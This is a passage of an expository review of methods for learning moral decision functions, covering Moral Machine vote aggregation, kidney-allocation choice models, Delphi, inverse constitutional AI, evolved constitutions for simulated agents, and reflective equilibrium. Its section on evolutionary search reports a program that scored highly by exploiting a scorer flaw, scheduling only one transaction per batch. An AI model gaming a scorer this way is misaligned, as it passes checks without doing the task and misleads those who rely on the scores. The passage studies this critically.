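Here β · (x − z) is the weighted sum of the differences between the outcomes, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. This is the Thurstone–Mosteller model. For pairs, it differs from a Bradley–Terry model with weighted features only in the exact shape of the curve. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts they will choose A over C 88% of the time, and Thurstone–Mosteller predicts 89%.

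Noothigattu and colleagues merged the models by averaging the voters' weights. A car in an emergency would not have time to run 1.3 million models, but it can compute one weighted sum per option. The researchers also proved that once a single model of this kind represents the whole society, the choice of voting rule stops mattering. The option with the highest score wins or ties under any rule that treats all voters equally, treats all options equally, and never penalises an option for gaining support.

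The voting rules stop conflicting only because the voters' models have already been averaged. Suppose two voters favour A by 1 point each and a third favours B by 3 points. The averaged weights put B ahead by a third of a point. But the voters' separate models give A an 84%, 84% and 0.1% chance of being preferred, an average of 56%, and a majority vote would also choose A.

Such reversals seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. On 3,000 test dilemmas with two options each, the merged model agreed with a vote among the separate models 98.2% of the time. With ten options, they agreed 95.1% of the time. These figures measure how closely the merged model reproduces the vote, not whether either method picks what the 1.3 million people would have picked, which is unknown.

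Each person's model is uncertain. Each person answered about 14 comparisons, fewer than the number of weights, so many sets of weights can fit their answers equally well. In a simulation with ten features and 20 voters, the learned models found the right winner among five options 84% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92% after 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out when the models are averaged. They also point to a project with a food charity in Pittsburgh, where many participants answered up to 100 comparisons and the individual models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

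*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) keeps the models separate and applies a voting rule to the preferences they output, with the aim of being fair over a series of decisions. If 60% of voters always favour the same kind of option, a merged model may choose it every time, while a proportional rule lets the other 40% decide some of the cases. The researchers tried this on the Moral Machine data with one model per country. The idea is attractive for a shared budget but harder to accept for cars, because whether a pedestrian survives could depend on whose turn it is to decide.

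### Editing the features before comparing the options

Noothigattu and colleagues' model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, as logistic regression does. The people interviewed about kidney choices often described a different approach, such as caring whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Cousins and colleagues therefore split the decision into two stages. A learned rule first edits each feature, which might mean ignoring it, applying a cutoff or making each extra year count for less. A fixed rule then compares the edited features and picks a patient.

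They derive this structure from axioms about a person's choice probabilities:

- Swapping the two patients must reverse the answer. If A beats B 70% of the time, B must beat A 30% of the time.
- The probabilities for A against B and for B against C determine the probability for A against C, through some continuous formula.
- For any patient and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is another patient whom the first would beat with exactly that probability.
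- If two features of a patient change, the effect of both changes can be worked out from the effect of each change alone.

The first three axioms together imply that each patient has a score and that the choice depends only on the difference between the scores, through an S-shaped curve. The fourth implies that the score is a sum in which each term is one edited feature. A looser version of the fourth axiom lets some features change how the others count. For participant P4, for example, years gained mattered only for patients without dependants. If every editing rule is a straight line and the curve is the Bradley–Terry curve, the model is logistic regression.

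The third axiom is an idealisation, because a survey with a few levels per feature cannot produce every probability. The second is more debatable because, as Cousins and colleagues acknowledge, real choices sometimes violate transitivity. They say that their axioms describe an ideal process which people might prefer to follow.

They compared their model with ten others, fitting each separately to every participant. The table gives the average accuracy of some of these models on held-out choices.

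| Model | Kidney study 1 | Kidney study 2 | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, cross-entropy loss | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Support vector machine | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Drift diffusion | 0.89 | 0.88 | not run |
| Small neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| One smooth curve per feature | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Bradley–Terry, neural scores | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

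The first four models describe different reasoning, but their accuracies on the real data are within two percentage points of each other, so accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer one to another. Logistic regression gives a second dependant as much weight as the first, while the two-stage model can give the first nearly all the weight. Drift diffusion, which also uses response times, treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold. The low figures in the last row come from using a neural network to produce the scores, so they aren't evidence against the Bradley–Terry formula, which logistic regression also uses.

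The difference between the models shows more clearly with the simulated people. One of them, DM1, is the noisy point-counter from the first section. The two-stage model predicted DM1's choices with 76% accuracy, and logistic regression with 74%. The two-stage model captured the jumps at the first dependant and after six years of waiting, which logistic regression missed because it fits a straight line to each feature. Neither model could have come close to 100%, because even a perfect copy of DM1's rule would predict only half of the tied comparisons and 84% of those with a one-point lead.

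The two-stage model beat the other models shown for every simulated person except DM5, who chooses the patient with more advantages. The axioms suggest this is because DM5's choices can form a cycle, which no model that gives each patient one score can reproduce. For example, suppose three patients have the values (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) on three features where more is better. The first beats the second on two features, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. Cousins and colleagues mention counting advantages as a possible second stage, but the version they fitted adds up the edited features. This is a limitation, since some of the people interviewed said they chose by counting advantages.

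### Letting a flexible model correct a simple one

The two-stage model gets its structure from psychology. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) instead use the data to find structure that a simple model is missing. They fit the simple model and a neural network to the same choices, find the dilemmas where the two models' predictions differ most, and revise the simple model until it predicts about as well as the network.

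Comparing the simple model directly with the data seems more natural, but it goes wrong in a large dataset. Let f be the true probability of a choice, y the observed share, which equals f plus noise, and g the simple model's prediction. Then, on average,

(y − g)² = (f − g)² + variance of the noise

With millions of dilemmas, the largest gaps between y and g mostly occur in the cases with the most extreme noise. A network trained on enough data smooths out the noise, so its predictions can be closer to f than the observed shares are.

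Agrawal and colleagues fitted models to about 15 million choices between two groups of pedestrians. Their simple model gave each of 20 character types a value and added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It predicted 75.6% of held-out choices, while a neural network predicted 76.8%.

The largest gap between the simple model and the data came from a dilemma with four humans on one side and a dog and three cats on the other. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 respondents chose to kill the humans, compared with between 11% and 26% in 44 similar dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues call this noise, but chance alone would move a share based on 649 separate people by only a percentage point or two. A fault in the data, such as repeated submissions, is more likely. The network predicted 17%, so comparing the simple model with the network correctly gave no reason to change the simple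 model. This method relies on the assumption that people judge similar dilemmas similarly, which Jonathan Dancy would not accept in general.

The gaps between the simple model and the network were more useful. Many involved a human crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal crossing legally on the other side. Most people swerved to save the human, but the simple model often predicted the opposite because its two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. The researchers added a principle that favours humans over animals regardless of other circumstances, and similar principles for five other contrasts, such as young against old. After three more rounds of revision, the simple model also reached 76.8%. Predicting the majority's choice for each exact dilemma would give 80.4%, though this figure is slightly inflated because the researchers calculated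 it on the same data.

Because a person has to identify the pattern in the gaps, the researchers tested three of their discoveries on new participants. When choosing between a human and a dog, participants saved the human 11 to 28 percentage points less often if the human was a criminal. They were more lenient towards children who crossed illegally alone than towards those who crossed with an adult, though one of the four predicted differences was not significant. When there was no crossing signal, participants treated people they valued less, such as large people compared with athletes, almost as if those people were crossing illegally.

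These are findings about what people do. To match the data better, the researchers gave the simple model a separate term for choices between criminals and animals. This change improves the model if the goal is to capture people's present judgements. Someone who thinks a criminal's life should count as much as anyone else's would say the change made the function worse, but they could at least find the term and delete it.

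### Delphi

Delphi outputs a moral judgement of a situation described in a sentence, with no list of features. Jiang and colleagues built it by fine-tuning a language model with 11 billion parameters on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On examples from the bank that were not used in training, its judgements were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model of the time without this training.

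The team put Delphi online in October 2021. Visitors quickly found bad answers, and according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it was easy to get racist, sexist and even pro-genocidal ones. Delphi also called it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children. The team itself found that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry, as reported in Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and the team released updates to block racist and sexist verdicts.

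The failures are consistent with the 92.8% accuracy because the test examples came from the same bank as the training examples, while visitors typed whatever they liked and often tried to cause trouble. Delphi eventually received over four million queries. Even if those had resembled the test examples, an error rate of 7.2% would have meant nearly 300,000 wrong answers.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argue that the problems are more fundamental than the error rate. Some of the judgements are not moral ones. For example, Delphi calls drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is a matter of health. The judgements also came from a narrow group of people. All five source datasets drew at least partly on the website Reddit, and where the datasets describe their annotators, most were white and lived in the United States. A model that fits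 such data perfectly will only mimic that group.

Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it records what people judge. Talat and colleagues' main objection is that a system that answers questions with verdicts such as "it's wrong" is telling people what to do, whatever its makers intend. Conflicting judgements are useful in a description of a society, but a single verdict hides them. Talat and colleagues add that moral views develop through debate and dissent, which the average opinion at one moment cannot replace, and that nobody can hold a program responsible for its verdicts.

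The point about annotators has some experimental support. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, put standard moral questionnaires to Delphi. Its answers gave most weight to care, fairness and individual autonomy, the pattern that earlier research found among younger Americans. Delphi also rejected every scenario in which someone causes harm for a greater good. A simple comparison would not have revealed this, because someone who thinks both options are wrong can still rank them. Delphi, for example, rates running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one.

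In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi is biased and inconsistent, but argue that leaving AI systems without moral training is worse. AI systems already screen job applications and drive cars, and most have no training in moral judgement. They also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to build ethics up from people's judgements and later added principles of justice that could overrule widely held beliefs. Jiang and colleagues intend Delphi as a first step in the bottom-up part of this approach.

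This reply answers the charge that Delphi's developers mistook popular opinion for moral truth, but in making it they also concede that Delphi lacks the part that would correct popular opinion. Rawls's 1951 procedure was also more selective than a crowd survey, because it relied on the considered judgements of competent judges, people who are informed and reasonable and have no stake in the case. The reply is a weaker answer to the objection about prescription, since a visitor who asks Delphi what to do still gets a verdict.

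The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It opens with the observation that millions of people already use chatbots and similar systems to help them make decisions, which makes the question more pressing than it was in 2021.

### Smaller networks and explicit values

Some recent work has returned to small models whose inner workings researchers can examine. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a network with about 104,000 parameters on Moral Machine choices in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*. It predicts 77% of held-out choices, about the same as Agrawal and colleagues' revised model, although the two used different parts of the data.

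The network does not automatically satisfy Cousins and colleagues' first axiom, so its answer can depend on which outcome is listed first. Goel and colleagues fix this by running the network on each dilemma in both orders and averaging the results. If the network gives outcome A a 70% chance in one order and 60% in the other, the final answer is 65% for A and 35% for B.

They then looked for the parts of the network that produce particular preferences. Adding a pregnant woman to a group made the network about 12 percentage points more likely to favour that group, and adding a criminal made it about 10 points less likely. The preference against criminals seemed to arise almost entirely in the first of the network's two layers. Goel and colleagues suggest that engineers could use such findings to remove a bias directly. The evidence that they can isolate the right parts is still weak. Switching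 off 45 neurons that seemed to carry the network's moral scores reduced its agreement with those scores only from 92.1% to 90.8%. Calling the preference a bias is also a moral judgement, because the network learned it from the same answers as everything else it learned.

Other researchers want the model to identify the values behind a choice. In the norm-selection methods described earlier, a person had to specify how far each action promotes each value. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with only the names of the values and try to learn the rest from behaviour. Their method learns what each value means in a given setting, as a measure of how well each step of a plan serves it, and how much weight each individual gives it. It learns from demonstrations of what people do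 and from pairwise comparisons between whole sequences of actions. They tested it on simulations of firefighting and of route choice on a road network based on Shanghai's.

Learning both parts at once makes underdetermination worse. Many different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour even when there is only one person and one value. In the route-choice case, the values are also correlated. If the fastest route is nearly always the cheapest too, a driver who takes it every day might care only about time, only about money, or about both.

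## Searching with language models for written principles and programs

A search over weighted sums can only change the weights, and GenEth can only change the bounds in its clauses. A search with a language model can consider almost anything that someone could write down, such as "prefer the patient whose children depend on them" or a page of computer code. The model can propose candidates and edit them using their scores. If a candidate is a sentence, the model can also apply it to cases. A program can be applied without a model, because the programming language fixes what each line does.

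### Inverse constitutional AI

In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, known as a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge which of two responses is better. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this process backwards. They start with people's recorded choices between pairs of chatbot responses, and look for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to make the same choices:

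find the list c, of at most n principles, that maximises agreement(p, M(c))

Here p stands for the recorded choices, M(c) for the choices that model M makes with the list in its prompt, and agreement is the share of pairs on which the two match. The search has five steps:

1. **Propose.** The model sees one pair of responses and the person's choice, and writes several principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair.
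2. **Group.** A second model converts each principle into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups similar principles.
3. **Thin out.** The program keeps one principle from each group, at random.
4. **Test.** For every pair, the model decides whether each principle favours the first response, favours the second or does not apply.
5. **Select.** The program drops principles that don't help to match the choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top few, usually five.

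Suppose there are 100 pairs. A principle that applies to 80 of them and is right on 45 scores 45 − 35 = 10. A narrower principle that applies to 20 and is right on 17 scores 17 − 3 = 14, so it ranks higher.

The formula compares whole lists, but the program scores principles one at a time, so five principles that all favour longer responses could fill the list and leave no room for one that explains the remaining choices. Findeis and colleagues offer an optional second round of grouping to prevent this.

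They first tested the method on artificial choices that followed known principles. One set of 30 pairs followed three arbitrary tastes: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. A second set favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, and a third reversed those choices. With the learned lists, GPT-3.5-Turbo matched 87%, 92% and 84% of the choices in the three sets. When the researchers skipped the last two steps and picked principles at random, it matched 52%, 69% and 31%, so proposing plausible principles is not enough. They searched for principles and scored them on the same 30 pairs, which inflates the results, but the learned principles often closely resembled the true ones.

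For real preferences, the researchers used AlpacaEval, in which four people judged each of 648 pairs of responses. They ran the search on 65 pairs and tested the lists on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with people about as often with a learned list as without one. This is weak evidence about the list's effect, because the model's choices already mostly matched the annotators'. The researchers therefore reversed every recorded choice and ran the search again. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without a list and 66% with one. The list clearly changed the model's choices, but taking the opposite of whatever GPT-4o chose without a list would have matched about 73%.

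Different lists can fit the same choices about equally well, partly because principles overlap. Longer responses usually contain more detail, so "choose the longer response" and "choose the more detailed response" would pick the same response in nearly all pairs. Many principles also fit the choices only weakly. On the full AlpacaEval data, a principle favouring overly long responses was right on 52% of the pairs it applied to. When the researchers repeated the search six times, three of the lists favoured long or redundant responses, yet one list contained a principle favouring concise ones. The random choice in the third step adds to the variation. Findeis and colleagues warn that a list may reproduce people's choices without containing their reasons, a case of underdetermination.

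A list can still expose something a designer would not want a function to learn. In two larger datasets, the principle favouring overly long responses applied to nearly every pair and matched 57% and 58% of choices.

Most of these choices concern style and usefulness more than morality. The experiment closest to a moral test used 100 judgements about which of two responses was less harmful. The resulting lists included principles against promoting illegal acts and helped GPT-4o-mini predict 1,000 new judgements of the same kind. They did not transfer well to data in which people had picked the more helpful response.

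### Evolving rules for a group of agents

Inverse constitutional AI proposes its principles once. An evolutionary search repeatedly scores, selects and changes candidates, as Montes and Sierra's genetic algorithm does, but here a language model rewrites the selected ones. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, used this method to write rules for six language-model agents in a simulated world.

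Two teams of three agents gather wood, stone and gems on a six-by-six grid and deposit them in building projects. They can also send messages, give resources away, steal and attack. Every ten turns an "Overseer" removes the agent that has deposited least, so at most two of the six survive all 40 turns. The search maximised

score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

with negative totals counted as zero. Productivity is how much of the projects the agents complete, survival is the share of agents alive at the end, and conflict measures attacks and thefts.

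The search began with rules that told agents to sabotage and hoard. It kept three populations of ten constitutions and copied the best ones between populations every five rounds. In each round, the model received a constitution with its score, productivity and conflict rate, and wrote a new version meant to improve on it, which the program scored in two simulations. After 30 rounds, the researchers compared the winner with three other constitutions, running each in ten simulations.

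| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The evolved constitution has seven rules. If several apply, the agent should follow the one highest on the list:

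1. If you are carrying something your team needs, deposit it immediately.
2. Keep your deposits above those of the lowest teammate.
3. If you are not carrying anything your team needs and are on a tile that has some, gather it.
4. Otherwise, move towards whatever your team lacks most.
5. Give any surplus to nearby teammates.
6. If your tile has two or more needed resources, broadcast its location, and otherwise avoid broadcasting.
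7. Do not attack or steal unless someone attacks you that turn.

Messages and gifts made up 62% of actions by agents told to be helpful, harmless and honest, compared with 0.9% under the evolved rules.

The evolved rules probably did raise output, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4.5 knew the objective, but the prompt they print describes the game without giving the score formula, whereas the model in the search saw its score after every attempt. The productivity figure also doesn't seem to fit the rules of the game. According to the paper, agents gather one unit per turn and the projects need 300 units. With the Overseer's removals, the six agents have only 180 turns between them, which is too few to reach 91%, so either the description or the figure must be wrong.

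Kumar and colleagues chose the score's three terms and their weights themselves, without drawing on other people's moral judgements. They cited the utilitarian concern for total welfare and John Rawls's concern for the worst off. But the Overseer caps survival at a third, and the evolved rules did no better on survival than the helpful, harmless and honest rules. Their whole lead of 0.307 came from output. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied the weights, but this does not support their choice of weights, because the evolved rules match or beat the other constitutions on all three terms and would win with any positive weights.

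The score also doesn't measure honesty or fairness. A constitution that had agents lie to their teammates would score the same unless the lying changed output, survival or conflict. The full text of the seventh rule gives protecting the score as the reason to avoid conflict. The score is a proxy that the designers wrote, like the formulas for equality and fairness in Montes and Sierra's tax simulation. To find a moral decision function in this way, researchers would need to replace the score with something like agreement with people's judgements.

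### How well evolutionary search works

Evolutionary program search became prominent through FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which found new mathematical constructions and algorithms. Three studies from 2026 examine the method using mathematics and engineering problems and small programs that control an agent on a grid, but none involves moral judgements.

A simpler method is to ask the model to write many programs from scratch and keep the best. Researchers usually compare the two methods by having each produce the same number of programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, point out that this favours evolution, because its prompts include earlier programs and grow as the search goes on. In 600 recorded runs, producing a program by evolutionary search took about six times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and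 write) as producing one from scratch.

With equal token budgets, evolution led fresh sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on one geometry problem about arranging points in a triangle, it led by 23% to 28%. Fresh sampling had nearly levelled off by the end while evolution was still improving, so a bigger budget might have widened the gap. The lead also depended on the model, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash it was 6% to 59% on the three engineering tasks. Kumar and colleagues compared their evolved rules with a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.5, so their comparison doesn't show how the best of many fresh attempts would have done.

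Keeping the best of many candidates also inflates scores. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which programs had to schedule batches of 100 transactions quickly. With one search method, a single run scored 4,766 on average and the best of forty scored 21,277. The winning program scheduled only one transaction per batch, which worked because the scorer never checked that the schedule was complete. Only two of the forty runs ended this way, so a researcher who ran the search once would probably have missed the flaw, but keeping the best of forty meant choosing a program that exploited it. When the researchers required complete schedules, the method's lead over fresh sampling fell from 406% to 2%. The number of runs can also change which method looks best. On a task about the cost of transferring data, one method came last of three with a single run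 and first with forty.

Luck has a similar effect even when the scorer has no flaw. Suppose a search tests 400 principles on 100 recorded choices, and no principle predicts choices better than a coin toss. If their predictions are independent, the highest-scoring principle will match about 65 of the recorded choices, but should match only about half of a new set.

A third problem is that the candidates may hardly differ. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) ran 150 chains in which a model rewrote a short program 300 times without any selection. They counted the different structures in each chain, treating programs that differed only in details such as "left" and "right" as having the same structure. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 structures. A traditional method, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, produced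 about 143.

The number of structures depended heavily on the wording of the request. Asking for "exploratory modifications" gave 140 structures on average, while asking for "a small mutation" gave fewer than two. The number also varied between models, from one in some chains by Claude Sonnet 4 to 225 in a chain by GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on. Gurkan and colleagues used a tiny programming language and did not test whether selection would push the model towards new structures.

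Flawed scorers and lucky scores should be just as much of a problem in a moral search, because they affect any search that keeps the best of many imperfectly scored candidates. The size of evolution's advantage would probably be different, since it changed with both the task and the model. It is less clear whether moral principles would converge as programs do. If they did, a search might generate fifty rewordings of "save the most years of life" and never test a principle that takes into account whether one patient had been promised the kidney. That principle would in theory be among the possible candidates, but the search would be unlikely to reach it.

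### The interpreter problem

A written principle has no fixed verdicts until someone or something reads it. If c is the text, M the model that reads it and x a case, the decision function is

f(x) = M(c, x)

and a change to either c or M can change the verdicts. Findeis and colleagues saw this when they gave lists learned from the reversed AlpacaEval choices to different models. GPT-4o matched 66% of the choices, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same lists. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku, which received the best-performing list, did better than GPT-3.5-Turbo but worse than GPT-4o.

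GPT-3.5-Turbo's weakness may explain some of this, since stronger models follow instructions more reliably. But two strong models can still disagree about what a word such as "harm" covers, even if they agree on easy cases. Wittgenstein's pupil, similarly, continues a number series as everyone else does up to 1,000 and then diverges. Adding a second text to explain how to read the first would not guarantee agreement, because the models could interpret that text differently too.

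More specific wording leaves less room for interpretation. In Kumar and colleagues' simulations, scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 under "be helpful, harmless and honest" and from 0.55 to 0.57 under the evolved rules. One agent that was carrying wood took the instruction to be honest as a reason to announce where it had found the wood, and spent its turn sending the message instead of depositing the wood. "Deposit immediately" is harder to interpret as a reason to send a message first.

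Even so, the evolved rules do not fully determine what the agents do. Read strictly, the sixth rule can never apply, although Kumar and colleagues argue that anyone who reads it will know exactly when agents will communicate. The rule concerns agents on a tile with needed resources. If such an agent is carrying something its team needs, the first rule requires it to deposit, and if not, the third rule requires it to gather. Both rules outrank the sixth. Someone who checked only the text would therefore have predicted no broadcasts, but agents broadcast three times in the run that the researchers describe.

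A function written as code always gives the same verdict for the same input. But someone still has to turn the situation into inputs, as the ethicist does for GenEth by scoring how much harm each action prevents. If a language model does this, the verdict still depends on how the model interprets the situation.

Researchers can read a constitution to find principles that nobody should want, but they have to test it to confirm the verdicts it leads to. Each test applies only to a particular text, model, prompt and settings, so they have to repeat it when any of these changes.

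### Asking a language model directly

Since the model reading the constitution contributes so much to the verdict, one could leave out the constitution and ask the model directly. *Who Gets the Kidney?* did this with nine models, which newer ones have since replaced. When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models nearly always chose the same patient as most people did. They disagreed with one another about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour the patient with fewer.

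The models also combined features more rigidly than people did. The researchers gave them the eight patient profiles that 289 people had compared in the earlier kidney exchange study. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the other features, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People usually put age first, but they sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. On several of the pairs that had divided Boerstler and colleagues' participants, most models disagreed with the human majority. These models gave more weight than people did to years gained and working hours, and less to waiting time.

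Details of the prompt changed some verdicts. Listing Patient B first reversed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference in 5 of 14 choices but made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-4o generally treated drinking as more important than age when the conversation included its earlier answers, but always chose the younger patient when each question stood alone. The study also reports reversals at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. These are less convincing because most models reversed on the same two pairs at both the lowest and the highest temperature, which looks more like a mix-up in the questions than an effect of temperature.

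To test whether examples of a person's choices improve prediction, the researchers showed each language model 20 choices by one person and asked it to predict that person's other 20, repeating this for 132 people. GPT-4o's accuracy was 57%, slightly lower than without the examples, and the best language model reached 64%. A decision tree fitted to the same 20 choices reached 77%, and a small neural network reached 82%. The examples contained useful information that the language models failed to use. Newer models may use it better, but a simple fitted model takes little compute and sets a baseline for them to beat.

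Further training worked better than examples in the prompt. After Qwen 3 14B was trained on 3,960 choices from the same people, its accuracy on new choices rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a decision tree trained on the same data. Unlike the tree, a language model could also use details outside the survey's three features. When the training data included coin flips, the language models began to flip coins too, but more than 60% of their flips were on choices where the person had picked a patient.

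## Searches that revise the judgements themselves

A fitted function can disagree with some of its training cases, but the recorded answers don't change, and every disagreement counts as an error in the function. GenEth is stricter about keeping the answers, because when two verdicts conflict, the ethicist adds a feature so that both can be kept. People who think about ethics, by contrast, sometimes find a principle so convincing that they give up a judgement it contradicts.

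The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this kind of adjustment for logic in the 1950s. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) explains that Goodman wanted to know how anyone can justify a rule of inference. His answer was that we change a rule if it allows an inference we refuse to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. John Rawls brought the method into ethics and named it reflective equilibrium.

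Rawls started from considered judgements, which people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, these judgements can concern a single case or a general principle, and Rawls treated even the firmest of them as only provisionally fixed. In a narrow equilibrium, a person finds principles that match their initial judgements and revises the few that don't fit. In a wide equilibrium, which Rawls preferred, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories from fields such as psychology, and their views may change greatly as a result. Rawls doubted that anyone could reach a wide equilibrium, since it would mean considering every plausible principle and argument.

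### A formal model

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns the narrow version of reflective equilibrium into a procedure a computer can run. The procedure starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic, the negation of each sentence, and a record of which sentences imply which. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept. These may conflict, as long as they don't include both a sentence and its negation. A theory is a consistent set of sentences, called principles, and its content is everything that follows from them.

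The score for commitments C and theory T depends on the starting commitments C₀. With the weights from the paper's main examples, it is

Z(C, T | C₀) = 0.35 × A(C, T) + 0.55 × S(T) + 0.10 × F(C | C₀)

A stands for account, S for systematicity and F for faithfulness. Each equals 1 − x², but x differs:

- For account, x is a total penalty divided by the number of sentences on the list, not counting negations. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to the penalty. Each sentence that the theory implies but on which the person has no view adds 0.3.
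- For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content.
- For faithfulness, x is the share of the list made up of starting commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

The computer picks the theory that scores highest with the starting commitments, then picks the commitments that score highest with that theory, and keeps alternating until neither changes. The score never falls and there are finitely many combinations, so the process always stops.

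### Giving up a judgement

Beisbart and colleagues' examples use seven sentences with no content. The kidney sentences below are invented, but they have the same logical relations.

| Sentence | If s₁ is true | If s₂ is true |
|---|---|---|
| s₁: The patient who gains more years should always get the kidney | – | false |
| s₂: The patient who has waited longer should always get the kidney | false | – |
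| s₃: A should get it if A gains more years and both have waited equally long | true | open |
| s₄: A should get it if A gains ten more years and B has waited one year longer | true | false |
| s₅: A should get it if A gains more years and has waited longer | true | true |
| s₆: B should get it if A gains one more year and B has waited ten years longer | false | true |
| s₇: A should get it if both gain equally and A has waited longer | open | true |

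Suppose someone starts with s₂, s₃, s₄ and s₅. These conflict, because s₂ rules out s₄. The best theory for them is s₁ alone. It contradicts s₂, which incurs a penalty of 1. It also implies s₁ and the negation of s₆, and because the person has no view on either s₁ or s₆, this adds another 0.6. Account is therefore 1 − (1.6/7)², or 0.948. The other two measures are both 1, so the total is 0.982.

Next, the computer revises the commitments. Accepting s₁ and rejecting s₆ improves account without reducing faithfulness, which leaves only s₂ to settle. Keeping s₂ puts account 1/49 below 1, for a total of 0.993, while replacing it with its negation puts faithfulness 1/49 below 1, for a total of 0.998. Account has the larger weight, so the person gives up s₂, the view that the longest wait always comes first. Adopting s₂ as their theory would have meant giving up both s₃ and s₄, for a total of 0.992.

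If the weights on account and faithfulness were swapped, the person would keep s₂ and finish with commitments that still contradict each other.

The model can also remove a judgement that contradicts nothing. In another of the paper's examples, the person accepts s₃, s₄, s₅ and s₇ and rejects s₆. The principle s₁ implies all of these judgements except s₇, where the two patients gain the same number of years. The person can leave s₇ unexplained, make it a second principle or drop it. Each option lowers a different measure by 1/49, so the choice depends only on the weights, and the person drops s₇ because faithfulness has the smallest weight. A rule that ranks patients by years gained and breaks ties by waiting time would have preserved all five judgements, but it is not one of the seven sentences.

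In the example where the person starts with s₃ to s₇, a score that gives one point per year gained and one per year waited fits all five judgements, but again no sentence on the list expresses it. The computer ends up with either s₁ or s₂, which tie for the best total, and the person has to abandon two reasonable verdicts in either case. The candidate set limits the result of any search, but here that limit also leads the person to change the judgements that might have revealed it.

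Beisbart and colleagues call a state a full equilibrium if it has the highest possible score and the commitments match the theory's content exactly. Account is then 1, so the score reduces to 0.35 + 0.55 × S + 0.10 × F. This is close to the fit criterion of an ordinary search that strongly prefers simple theories. The formal model is therefore closer to ordinary fitting than the informal method is.

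The model leaves out new judgements made along the way. The person in the first example ends up passing over someone who has waited ten years longer, so that another patient can gain one more year. A real person might recoil at this and reconsider s₁. In the model, faithfulness applies only to the judgements the person held at the start. Some philosophers, such as Michael DePaul, give starting judgements no priority over later ones.

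### What the simulations found

Because the computer alternates between changing the theory and changing the commitments, it can stop at a state that neither change improves alone, even though making both at once would. This seems to be uncommon in small problems. Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random sets of starting commitments on the seven sentences, and 95% of the endpoints had the best possible score. Of those, 75% were full equilibria. When they varied the weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

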